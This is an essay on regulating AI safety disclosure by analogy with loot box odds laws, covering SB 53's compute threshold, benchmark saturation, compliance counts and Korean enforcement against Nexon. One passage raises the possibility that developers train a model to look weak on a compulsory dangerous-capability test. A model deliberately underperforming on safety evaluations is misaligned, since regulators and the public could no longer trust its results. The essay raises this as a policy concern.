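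OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another common measure in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts and compresses text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Both companies have now published their pretraining loss over time.

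Pretraining loss, a single number that several companies measure in a similar way, is closer to a drop rate than anything in the present laws. But it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. Kaplan supports shared measures but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

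The argument against naming specific tests in a law is that tests quickly become less informative. Developers often justify a release by showing that a model scores below some level on a test of dangerous skills. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* is about when this stops working. If a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer show that its abilities are limited. The Virology Capabilities Test is already approaching this point, since Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average. If a legislature had made this test compulsory in 2025, it would now be collecting scores that are of little use for measuring how far ahead of the experts each new model is.

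The available tests may also not be good enough for the job. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expect of them. The evaluation group METR reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If a test were compulsory, developers would also know years ahead which score the public would see, and could train a model to look weak on it or neglect better tests.

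These are good reasons to keep the names of tests out of a statute, but much weaker reasons not to fix how developers report. Developers will still need to state the version, the safeguards and the number of attempts when a harder virology test appears. South Korea's law fixes what a company must disclose about each item without naming any game's items, and the regulator has filled gaps through case studies and briefings. An AI agency could do the same with a short list of risks, a reporting template and perhaps a few common tests that it replaces every year. It could keep each old test alongside its replacement for a year, so that readers could tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

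### Models below the compute threshold

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders' estimates had typically been much higher.

The three American statutes count operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the first stage of training. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 4 × 10²⁵ afterwards would therefore exceed the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the Anthropic figure includes these later operations. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models used more.

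Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties attach to particular models. If a new Claude model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then on a plain reading of SB 53:

- Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for it.
- The required framework would not have to cover it.
- The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to claims about it, because the law defines that risk in terms of frontier models.
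- Anthropic would not have to tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it, though the law encourages companies to do so.

A third consequence is that a developer could voluntarily publish a system card for this model, include a false result, and not break SB 53, although general laws against deceiving customers might still apply. A company that never crossed the threshold would not be a frontier developer, however large its revenue or capable its models.

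The gap will probably grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now use 10²⁶ operations to build a model that is as capable as Fable 5 and no safer. A law that covers only models above 10²⁶ operations would not apply to it.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach. Anyone who opens a game can see whether it sells loot boxes, which trigger the duty to disclose odds, and whether it has an odds table. When an AI model has no transparency report, outsiders can't tell whether the developer broke the law unless they know how much computing power went into the model. Only the developer has that figure, and public estimates for Claude were often wrong.

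California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still cover frontier AI. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, and making them requires a new act. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments replaced a power for the Attorney General to adjust the law's scope with this yearly report.

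The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It is only a presumption, since a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category and the Commission can designate a model that used less. Some models that the American laws don't cover will therefore still need a full report in Europe. Lowering the American threshold to match would help for only about two years if efficiency kept tripling every year.

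A more lasting rule might require any developer above the revenue limit to report on each general-purpose model that is more capable than its last, or on its best released model at any time. Revenue is easier to verify than training computation, and a company can't reduce it by finding a more efficient algorithm. The rule would miss a small company with a very capable model, so a compute threshold would still be useful alongside it.

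The practical loss is small for now, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. But the legislature passed SB 53 because it did not want to depend on voluntary publication. A developer under commercial pressure could drop the safety chapters from the system card of a model below the threshold, and California could not use SB 53 to make the developer restore them.

### Whether publication could help attackers

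Unlike a loot box's drop rates, an evaluation report could, in principle, help an attacker by showing which model is best at virology or which prompts got past the safeguards. A detailed account of a threat simulation might reveal which steps novices found hardest and how the model helped them complete those steps. For these reasons, some people would send most results only to the government.

The danger of publishing depends heavily on the kind of detail. An attacker would learn little from a score of 0.58 on a virology test that they couldn't learn from a few hours with the model. The same is true of the test version, the number of attempts and the expert average, which are most of what STREAM calls for. The test questions, successful attack prompts and transcripts are more sensitive, and a reader can understand a result without seeing them. SB 53 requires only summaries and permits redactions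 for public safety, so developers don't have to publish the sensitive material.

The weakness is that the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it may be tempted to withhold embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. The EU reduces this problem by letting the AI Office compare the public summary with the full report. Illinois will give its independent auditors the unredacted versions from 2028. Under either system, someone outside the company can notice when a redaction protects the company's reputation more than the public.

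### Whether a state can compel publication

The other objection is constitutional. The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to make people or companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels particular speech, so the state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

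Courts apply an easier standard to ordinary commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as health and safety. A loot box drop rate easily fits this standard, as do a model's release date and supported languages.

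An assessment of catastrophic risk is less clearly a fact. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been sceptical of several laws that required companies to disclose more than plain facts. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it blocked a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it upheld a block on a rule that required online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism.

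A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same fault, because it makes companies write publicly about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree sharply about how likely one is. But California does not dictate what the company concludes. The glyphosate warning put the state's view on a product whose maker disagreed with that view, while an AI developer may report that it tested for catastrophic risk and found no such risk. The two cases from 2024 also concerned companies' judgements about other people's speech. SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own product, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the state has a very compelling interest in preventing mass deaths.

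The reply seems stronger to me than the objection, but the law is still at risk, more so for some parts of the report than for others. A court is more likely to treat a test score as a fact than a company's opinion about whether its model is dangerous. A template for reporting the score, the version of the test, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards would therefore probably be easier to defend than the present duty to summarise a risk assessment. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind the federal courts that cover New York and Illinois, so courts could uphold one state's law and strike down a nearly identical law in another.

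## Counts of who publishes what

Researchers have counted how many top-selling mobile games publish their loot box odds in China, Britain, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan. In most of these places, a majority of games with loot boxes publish odds for at least one of them, though often where players will struggle to find them. Where researchers checked every loot box they could find, far fewer games published odds for all of them. Reports of compliance often mix up these two measures, so a British rate of 8.6% has appeared beside a Korean rate of 84.4%. For AI, most published counts measure companies' general openness more than whether a particular model was released with its safety results.

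### How a compliance count works

A compliance count is the number of products in a sample that make the required disclosure. Nearly all the loot box counts use a method that Leon Xiao and various colleagues developed. The sample is the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country on a given day. A researcher plays each game for up to an hour, looking for anything random that costs real money. If there is a loot box, the researcher looks for its odds, takes screenshots and writes down the steps a player would need to reach the odds. The compliance rate is the share of loot box games that disclosed odds.

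Small differences in method can change the result a great deal. Some counts check one loot box per game, while others check every loot box found within the hour. Suppose a game sells five loot boxes, and each has an 84% chance of having published odds, independently of the others. The game would pass a check of one box 84% of the time, but a check of all five only 42% of the time (0.84⁵). In practice the chances are not independent, since a company that forgets one box may forget others, but checking every box will nearly always give a lower rate.

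An hour is also too short to find every loot box. In South Korea, the researchers found none in three games that Google's app store labelled as having random paid items. This doesn't bias the compliance rate much, because games with no known loot box are left out of the calculation. The choice of games matters more. Researchers have already studied and reported the top-selling games, sometimes more than once, so these probably comply better than obscure ones.

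### What the counts found

In June 2020, three years after China's law took effect, Xiao and colleagues found loot boxes in 91 of the top 100 games there. They checked one loot box per game and found odds for 87, a compliance rate of 95.6%. But only five games (5.5%) showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. In the other 82, players had to look for them elsewhere in the game or on its website.

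Britain had no law requiring odds disclosure in June 2021, so companies there had only Apple's worldwide rule to follow. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2022) found odds in 48 of 75 games with loot boxes, or 64%. Only one game showed them automatically, and 26 put them behind a generic symbol such as a question mark. To find the odds in 8 Ball Pool, a player had to open the settings menu, scroll to the bottom, tap two buttons and scroll through a web page. The journal version assumes that the other 27 games published no odds, because the researchers had searched harder than an ordinary customer would. Even if a few of these games published odds, they were no use to players who couldn't find them.

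The South Korean count began on 22 March 2024, the day the country's disclosure law took effect. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found loot boxes in 90 of the 100 top games and disclosed odds in 76 of those 90 (84.4%). The study stopped at the first loot box in each game and left out paid upgrades and combinations, which the law also covers but which are hard to assess in an hour.

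Some of the failures look more like carelessness than concealment. EA Sports FC Mobile had a button labelled "probability information" that led to an error page. A baseball game published odds for its other loot boxes but not for the one the researchers had found. Brawl Stars published odds only in English, on a support website that the game didn't link to. The researchers were also fairly lenient. They passed one game that told players to consult its "official cafe", an online forum that players could fully use only after a Korean identity check.

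Compliance fell as the requirement became more specific. Of the 90 games with loot boxes, 60% gave odds for each individual item, and 47.8% said whether the loot box was permanent or available for a limited time. Forty-seven games disclosed a pity system, but only 12 of them listed every item the system could guarantee, with its odds. Just over a third of the 90 games had what the researchers called a reasonably prominent disclosure, meaning the purchase page showed the odds or had a button that mentioned probabilities.

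In *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations*, Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026) sampled Taiwan's top games in September 2025, when Taiwan's law had been in force for more than two years. Of the 93 games with loot boxes, 83 (89.2%) gave odds for at least one. Only 34 gave odds for every loot box the researchers found, and only 23 did so in the required format, as percentages for each item.

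Companies complied less often with Taiwan's requirement to warn players that they may not get the item they want. The warning appeared in the materials of 22 of the 93 games, but four of those placed it somewhere that didn't satisfy the law. For another 21 games, companies had copied the requirement into their terms and conditions without showing the warning itself. The terms of Genshin Impact, one of the best-known games of this kind, state that the company should display the warning, so the company evidently knew about the rule, but the researchers could not find the warning in any of the required places.

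### The British figure of 8.6%

Britain's industry principles came into full effect on 18 July 2024. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) examined the top 100 games from January 2024 and the top 100 from July. In the July sample, 51 of the 81 games with loot boxes (63.0%) gave odds for at least one. Only seven (8.6%) gave odds for every loot box found within an hour.

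The 8.6% figure is therefore accurate, but South Korea's 84.4% covers only the first loot box found in each game. Min-ho (2025), in *Publishers in a Limbo as Korea Weaponizes Instant $700K Penalties*, compares the two figures and attributes the difference to active enforcement. Comparing Britain's 63.0% with South Korea's 84.4% is fairer, though it still slightly favours Britain, where a game could pass on the basis of any of its loot boxes. Nobody knows what South Korea's rate would be if researchers checked every loot box, but in Taiwan that check lowered the rate from 89.2% to 36.6%.

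| Place and date of sample | Games with loot boxes, out of 100 | Odds for one loot box | Odds for every loot box found |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, June 2020 | 91 | 95.6% | Not checked |
| Britain, June 2021 | 75 | 64.0% | Not checked |
| South Korea, March 2024 | 90 | 84.4% | Not checked |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | 86 | 34.9% | Not checked |
| Britain, July 2024 | 81 | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Taiwan, September 2025 | 93 | 89.2% | 36.6% |

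Xiao and Lund also asked for enforcement, which is unusual for such a count. In June 2024 they sent the British government and Ukie, the trade body, a list of the games that had failed in the January sample, with screenshots. When they checked again after 18 July, 70 of the games that had failed to publish odds for every loot box were still on sale and still sold loot boxes, and none had fixed the problem.

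Before collecting any data, Xiao and Lund announced that they would treat 95% as satisfactory and anything under 80% as inadequate. They invited the government and Ukie to commit to their own standards in advance, but both refused. Without a standard, almost any result is open to argument, since an industry body could call 63% a decent start and a campaigner could call it a disgrace.

### South Korea's official counts

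GRAC, the Korean regulator, has more staff than any research team, and its figures cover far more games. It monitors the 100 most popular games on several platforms and also looks into games after player complaints or media reports, so its figures don't come from a fixed sample and are harder to interpret.

Xiao and Park report that in the first 100 days of the law, GRAC monitored 1,255 cases and asked companies to make 266 corrections, equal to 21.2% of the cases. Companies had made 185 of the corrections by the time GRAC reported these figures in July 2024. Min-ho describes the same numbers as violations among 1,255 games, and dates the monitoring to the period after August 2025. But a case is probably not the same as a game, since one game can come up several times, so the figures don't show that about a fifth of games broke the law.

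A later count covers October 2025 to May 2026, the first months in which large foreign companies had to appoint a representative in South Korea. GRAC sent 106 correction requests through 23 of these representatives, according to 문 (2026), in *'출범 3개월' 게임위 확률형 피해구제센터…609건 피해 접수*, and 12 foreign games left the Korean app stores after their companies failed to act. This count leaves out companies too small to need a representative, which are most of the foreign companies that receive correction requests. Of the 277 foreign companies that received requests over three years, only 40 had to appoint a representative, according to data given to a member of parliament (곽 (2026), in *불법 환전 재발·해외 게임사 관리 사각지대…게임위 사후 관리 도마(종합)*).

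In the same data, which company looks worse depends on what is counted. One Chinese company received 30 requests about six games, while a French company received 22 requests about 19 games. The Chinese company looks worse by number of requests and the French one by number of games, but in a count of companies each counts once.

This makes the most alarming Korean statistic difficult to interpret. According to Yoon & Yang, the "violation rate among overseas game companies" was 72% in 2025, up from 67% a year earlier. The phrase seems more likely to be a loose translation of the share of all violations that involved foreign companies than to mean literally that 72% of foreign companies broke the rules. About 60% of the 266 corrections in the first 100 days concerned foreign companies' games, and 67% for the whole of 2024 would be a modest step up. Yoon & Yang don't report how many companies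 were inspected, which would be needed to calculate a rate per company.

If 72% is a share of violations, it could have risen without foreign companies behaving any worse. Suppose GRAC found 67 foreign and 33 Korean violations one year, then 67 foreign and 26 Korean violations the next. The foreign share would rise from 67% to 72% only because Korean companies had improved. Until GRAC's definition is clear, the figures don't show that compliance is getting worse.

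The number of violations found also depends on how many checks GRAC carries out. It carried out 128 in January 2025 and an average of 1,280 a month from February to November. It relies on temporary inspectors, and 곽 reports that only 18 of its 24 positions were filled in October 2026. GRAC will tend to find more violations in a year when it has more inspectors, even if the games don't change.

### Whether a law works better than self-regulation

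The disclosure rate was much higher in China, at 95.6%, than in Britain, at 64.0%. Xiao, Henderson and Newall called this conclusive evidence that a law works better than self-regulation, but the samples were taken a year apart and contained different games, from countries where companies and players have different habits. Apple's rule also applied in both countries, so the comparison was between a law combined with Apple's rule and Apple's rule alone.

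A stronger argument for the law is that 94.3% of the games in their British sample that were also available in China published odds in Britain. The obvious explanation is that companies built one version to satisfy Chinese law and sold it everywhere, though companies able to enter the Chinese market may also be larger and more careful than the rest. Either way, the rate among the other games in the British sample must have been well below 64%.

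South Korea's disclosure rate of 84.4% is well below China's 95.6%, although both countries have laws and South Korea's is much more detailed. Timing may partly explain the gap, because the Korean count started on the law's first day, while Chinese companies had had three years to comply. The Chinese count also included games that published their odds on a website, while the Korean count included such games only if the purchase page at least gave directions to the odds. Brawl Stars failed in South Korea for this reason and might have passed under the Chinese method.

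The Netherlands had the lowest disclosure rate in any of these counts, 34.9%, even though its consumer regulator says that existing law already requires companies to publish odds. The rate was partly so low because the Dutch sample contained many simulated casino games, which the researchers counted as selling loot boxes. Without those games it was 48.4%, still below Britain's. Xiao and Park note that Dutch regulators had not enforced consumer law against game companies over loot boxes.

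A before-and-after comparison within South Korea would be ideal, since the industry there policed itself from 2017 until the law took over. However, the only figures for that period come from the industry's own monitoring body, which consistently reported compliance above 90%. The body probably checked only the most obvious loot boxes, since its figures would otherwise mean that the law made compliance worse. It published a monthly list to shame offenders, and Dota 2 stayed on the list for more than five years.

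The fairest comparison available is probably between Taiwan and Britain, on the share of top games that disclosed odds for every loot box found. Both samples used the same ranking and the same one hour of play, and they were taken 14 months apart. The share was 36.6% in Taiwan, where a law required disclosure, and 8.6% in Britain, which relied on self-regulation. This supports having a law, but nearly two-thirds of the top games in Taiwan were breaking it.

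The British study suggests that enforcement matters more than a rule's legal status. The industry principles also require companies to state before download that a game contains loot boxes, and this rule, unlike the odds requirement, had an outside enforcer. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, had ruled against several companies for omitting the statement, and Xiao had brought similar complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands. Between the two checks in 2024, 11 of 72 offending games added the statement, while none of the 70 games with missing odds added them. Enforcement doesn't explain the whole difference, because adding a sentence to an app store page takes minutes and publishing odds for dozens of loot boxes takes longer. But the games, country and months were largely the same, which rules out most other explanations.

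Almost all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, whose most frequent author openly argues for stricter regulation. They publish their screenshots and usually fix their methods in advance, so a sceptic could check the work. GRAC checked one finding, Xiao and Park's report of 31 games that sold loot boxes without the label Google's app store provides for this. It agreed about 30 of them and could not examine the other. *Far from Perfect Compliance* (Xiong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to Japan.

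Overall, a law probably does raise compliance, especially if somebody enforces it, but these counts can't show by how much.

### Counts of what AI developers publish

The best-known count for AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, covering training data, computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. Each item disclosed earns one point. Ten developers averaged 37 points in 2023, and 14 developers averaged 58 in May 2024. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14.

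These averages rose and fell partly because the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and some developers disclosed information for the first time to score better. The 2025 edition had new questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some of the fall was real, but the average would have moved even if no company had changed what it published.

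The index is also too broad to show whether developers publish safety results. A company can earn most of its points by carefully documenting its data and licences, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean it publishes more than Anthropic about whether its models could help someone make a pathogen.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that three of seven leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. That is 43%, well below the share of Korean games that published odds. But with only seven companies, one more developer reporting such tests would raise the share by 14 percentage points, so the names are more informative than the percentage.

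In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. Most of the companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A zero might mean that a company's security was poor, or only that the company had disclosed nothing about it. Loot box counts avoid this ambiguity because the rule only requires companies to publish the odds, so a company that publishes nothing has broken it.

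All these counts predate California's SB 53. A proper count under that law would check whether the developer of every covered model published a transparency report on time, and whether large developers' reports contained the required summaries. Outsiders would struggle to list the covered models, because they usually can't tell which ones exceed the computing threshold. Researchers could instead count every major release from the large developers and report separately how many had no safety results, without calling each one a breach.

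They could then record a few details for each evaluation, such as the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how many attempts it had. The Korean results suggest that compliance would be lower for these details. Most games in Korea published some odds, but only a quarter of those that disclosed a pity system described it as fully as the rules required. Counting only whether each AI model had a system card would probably make the industry look very good.

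Counts of AI disclosures, though, have no equivalent of the last column in the table of loot box counts. A researcher in Taiwan could play a game, find a fourth loot box and see that it had no odds, but a reader can't tell whether a system card leaves out a biology test that the developer ran. In Britain, checking every loot box cut the apparent compliance rate from 63.0% to 8.6%, so the lack of a similar check is a serious weakness in any outside count for AI.

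### Late and missing system cards

Timing is easier to check, because release dates are public. Several well-known releases in 2024 and 2025 came with their safety documents late, or without them:

| Model or product | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | Almost three months later |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
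| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

These delays broke no American law at the time, though critics argued that some broke the companies' own promises. Google explained its delay by describing the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get its own system card. Google had decided what counted as a release, OpenAI had decided which models needed a card, and each then complied with its own definition. SB 53 now settles both questions by setting a deadline for the report and a computing threshold for which models need one.

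Someone counting at the end of 2025 would have found documents for four of these five products but missed the delays. The delays matter because many people try a new model in its first weeks, and a business deciding then whether to adopt it would not have had the safety results. Anyone counting SB 53 reports should therefore check on the day of release and save a copy of the page, since a developer can add or revise a document later.

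The failures in the two industries are otherwise fairly similar. Game companies put odds behind an unmarked symbol or at the bottom of a settings menu. The largest AI developers usually announce their system cards, but a particular result may be on page 140, with no standard place for it. Partial disclosure is common in both industries. Where the rules leave the format open, companies choose one that suits them. As a result, Chinese players had to search websites for odds, and readers of system cards have to compare developers that use different tests.

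### Published figures and true figures

These counts all measure whether a company published a figure, not whether the figure is true. Xiao and Park found odds in 76 Korean games but did not open enough loot boxes to test those odds. A developer earns the same point on the transparency index for a result from a weak test as for an accurate one.

Korean players seem to worry more about false odds than missing ones. Of the complaints GRAC received in the law's first 100 days, 49% alleged that a company had manipulated its odds, while 37% concerned unpublished odds. Someone checking only whether games publish odds can, within an hour, confirm that a game's odds are missing. But they would record the games accused of manipulation as compliant, including MapleStory, whose publisher the KFTC had fined in January 2024 for misleading players about their odds.

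## Enforcement cases over false or missing disclosures

In January 2024, the Korea Fair Trade Commission imposed the largest Korean fine over loot box odds on Nexon, the company behind MapleStory. The fine came to about 2% of sales of the item involved, and Nexon is still contesting it in court. In another case, a company that misled players about its odds paid only 2.5 million won (about $1,800). The new AI laws set maximum penalties, but no state appears to have collected a penalty yet. An early complaint under California's SB 53 depended on how to interpret a plan that the developer had written itself.

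### MapleStory's cubes

In the online role-playing game MapleStory, players paid about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50) for a cube, an item that replaces the bonuses on a character's equipment with randomly chosen ones. According to KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024), every bonus was equally likely when Nexon introduced cubes in May 2010, but in September it made the popular ones rarer. From August 2011 to March 2021, some of the results that players wanted most could not appear. TechRaptor's *Nexon Apologizes After Regulator Imposes 9 Million Fine for Violations in MapleStory* explains that Nexon had made it impossible for certain bonuses to appear twice on the same item.

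Changes like these are very profitable and hard to notice. Suppose a bonus has a drop rate of 2%, so a player needs 50 cubes on average to get it, which costs 100,000 won. Halving the drop rate doubles the average cost. If the company cuts the rate to zero, a determined player keeps paying until they give up. In all three cases the player mostly sees failed attempts, and after 80 failures they can't tell whether they have been unlucky or the bonus is impossible to get.

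Nexon published no odds for cubes during these years, and in August 2011 it told players in a notice that nothing about cubes had changed. *Korean FTC Fines Nexon US$8.8 Million for Allegedly Manipulating Draw Odds* (Hodgkins, 2024) reports that Nexon announced minor changes to the game 449 times but never the changes that made the odds worse. The silence was apparently deliberate. Nexon's staff described the new odds internally as something players could "discover through adventure", according to Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine*. They were also told to delay answering players' questions, because a quick answer would only bring more questions sooner.

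Tampere University's *United by Dissatisfaction* describes how players organised within days in early 2021 and pressed Nexon to publish the odds. One slogan, in translation, was "Is this a game or gamble? Even casinos disclose odds". Nexon gave way in March and published the chance of each bonus on each line of an item, along with the chance of a cube raising the item's grade. The figures showed that some results were impossible. Orange Mushroom's *Restoring Customers’ Trust, Cube Probability and Logic, & Further Compensation* (2021) is a fan translation of the notices. The KFTC opened its investigation also in March.

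The KFTC fined Nexon 11.642 billion won (about $8.9 million), the most it had ever imposed under the Electronic Commerce Act. The fine also covered another Nexon game, Bubble Fighter, in which the company had worsened the odds of an item for a bingo event and published false notices about it. The KFTC had already fined Nexon 939 million won in 2018 for false information about random items in the shooting game Sudden Attack. Nexon was selling cubes with secretly reduced odds at the time of that earlier fine, and continued to do so for almost three more years.

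Players also sought refunds. One sued in 2021 to recover the 11 million won they had spent on the game. In November 2024 the Supreme Court ordered Nexon to return 5% of it, or 550,000 won (about $400), as The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices* reports. The lower court chose 5% after considering the nature of the game, the player's motives and the scale of the purchases, according to Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*. The court could not calculate an exact loss, because the player had received working cubes and nobody knew how many they would have bought with accurate information.

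Mediation was much more productive. The Korea Consumer Agency, a public body, took up the claims of about 5,800 players together, and Nexon accepted a settlement worth about 21.9 billion won, nearly twice the fine. Jeon and colleagues describe this as the largest amount ever awarded through collective mediation.

### Nexon's suit against the fine

Nexon asked the Seoul High Court in February 2024 to cancel the fine, but more than two and a half years later the court had not ruled. 정 (2026) reports in *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로* that the court had twice closed arguments and then reopened the case, and that it set another hearing for 28 October after not ruling on 2 September 2026 as planned.

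Nexon's main argument is that the KFTC is applying a new rule to old conduct. South Korea did not require companies to publish odds until March 2024, and Nexon maintains that the disputed conduct took place before 2016. Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"* covered the final pleadings in April 2026. Nexon's lawyers argued there that since the KFTC does not object to the company's original failure to publish the odds, it should not treat a failure to announce a change in them as deception. They added that nobody had shown that players were actually misled.

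The KFTC replied that a seller deceives its customers when it makes a product worse without telling them, even if no law requires it to publish odds. It cited internal documents about the need to conceal the change. It also argued that the deception continued for as long as Nexon sold cubes without correcting players' beliefs, which matters because Nexon says the time limit for a penalty has passed.

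Nexon's point about inconsistency is somewhat persuasive for the silent changes, since a player who has never seen any odds has no definite figure to be wrong about. It doesn't apply to the August 2011 notice, which was false regardless of what the law on odds required. The Supreme Court had also already found, in the player's refund case, that Nexon's failure to announce the changes was deceptive, though under the civil code.

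Lee Cheol-woo, the lawyer who represented the player in the Supreme Court, expects the judges to reduce the fine if they change anything, while another expert thought they might accept that the fine was retroactive (both quoted in NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026)). If the KFTC wins, the ruling will be the first to find that changing odds in this way breaks the Electronic Commerce Act.

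The present disclosure law would have prevented most of this dispute. If Nexon had published a rate of 2% and secretly set the actual rate to 1%, the KFTC could have compared the two numbers instead of arguing about what Nexon's silence implied.

### False odds at Webzen and Krafton

In the case against Webzen, another Korean company, the mobile game MU Archangel displayed odds of about 0.25% to 1.16% for rare rewards in three kinds of paid random draw. But players had no chance of getting these rewards until they had made between 51 and 150 draws, depending on the item, after which the chance rose sharply. A player who believed the odds were 1% would expect about a 40% chance of at least one reward in 50 draws, when the real chance was zero.

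The KFTC announced its penalty against Webzen in November 2025. MLex's *South Korea's Webzen sanctioned for deceptive loot-box odds in MU Archangel* (2025) reports a fine of 158 million won ($108,000). GRC Report's *South Korea Cracks Down on Deceptive Game Draw Rates as Webzen Fined* reports 1.58 billion won, which looks like a conversion error, because MLex attached the official statement and MLex's dollar figure matches the smaller sum. Webzen had misled 20,226 players, so the fine was about 7,800 won ($5) per player.

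Even this penalty was harsher than usual. Earlier in 2025, the KFTC had imposed only minor penalties in four similar cases because the companies had fixed the problem and compensated players widely. Webzen, by contrast, had refunded fewer than 5% of its affected players. Krafton, the company behind PUBG: Battlegrounds, was presumably one of the four. Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission fined Krafton KRW 2.5 million over alleged misleading claims* (2025) records that in June 2025 Krafton received corrective orders and a fine of 2.5 million won, a trivial amount for a company with a worldwide hit, for misleading players about the odds of random items.

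The KFTC sensibly rewards refunds, because they return players' money without a lawsuit. But a company that expects to escape with a refund and a token fine has little to lose by publishing false odds, since it keeps the money unless it is caught, in which case it returns roughly what it took.

### A coding error and a full refund

The mobile game MapleStory: Idle RPG, which went on sale worldwide on 6 November 2025, contained a coding error that applied the wrong values to some paid items. Nexon found and fixed an error that it later admitted critically affected play, but did not tell players. Players were already suspicious about attack speed, which many had paid to improve. Some recorded the game, examined it frame by frame, and found that raising attack speed from 66.76% to as much as 99.99% made no difference. Sports Kyunghyang's *Nexon offers ‘full refunds of all post-launch payments’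 amid probability controversy* (2026) describes their analysis.

Nexon responded much faster than it had with cubes. It apologised on 26 January 2026, and two days later offered every player a full refund of all purchases since the launch, which it had never done before. A players' association had just complained to the KFTC, and withdrew the complaint after the offer. Players who took cash had to accept restrictions on their accounts, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Nexon to refund MapleStory Idle RPG players following pricing error* (2026). Nexon was still calculating the cost of the refunds, but did not plan to revise its financial forecast for 2025.

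Nexon's honest mistake became a scandal largely because the company had hidden the correction. AI developers could easily face the same choice about whether to disclose a correction. If a developer discovers after release that a grading error made its model look less dangerous, its original statement may have been honest and reasonable, so SB 53's good-faith exception would probably cover it. But if the developer replaces the figure in the system card without saying so, readers who relied on the old figure won't know it has changed. SB 53 has no express rule on announcing corrections to a published result. South Korea's rule that changes to odds be announced in advance could be adapted to require a dated list of corrections in every system card.

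### Genshin Impact in the United States

The US has no national law that requires companies to publish loot box odds, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In January 2025 it reached a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, which runs the game Genshin Impact outside China. Yoon & Yang's *Punitive Damages and Other Special Legal Provisions for Litigation* (2025) lists the FTC's allegations, which included misrepresenting the odds of prizes, misleading players about what prizes would cost, and marketing random items to children. The settlement also required Cognosphere to describe its odds accurately, disclose the exchange rates of its game currencies, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to anyone under 16.

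The $20 million is larger than Nexon's fine, but it wasn't only for the odds. The settlement also resolved allegations that the company had broken a children's privacy law, and it set no separate amount for the odds. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the odds were misleading.

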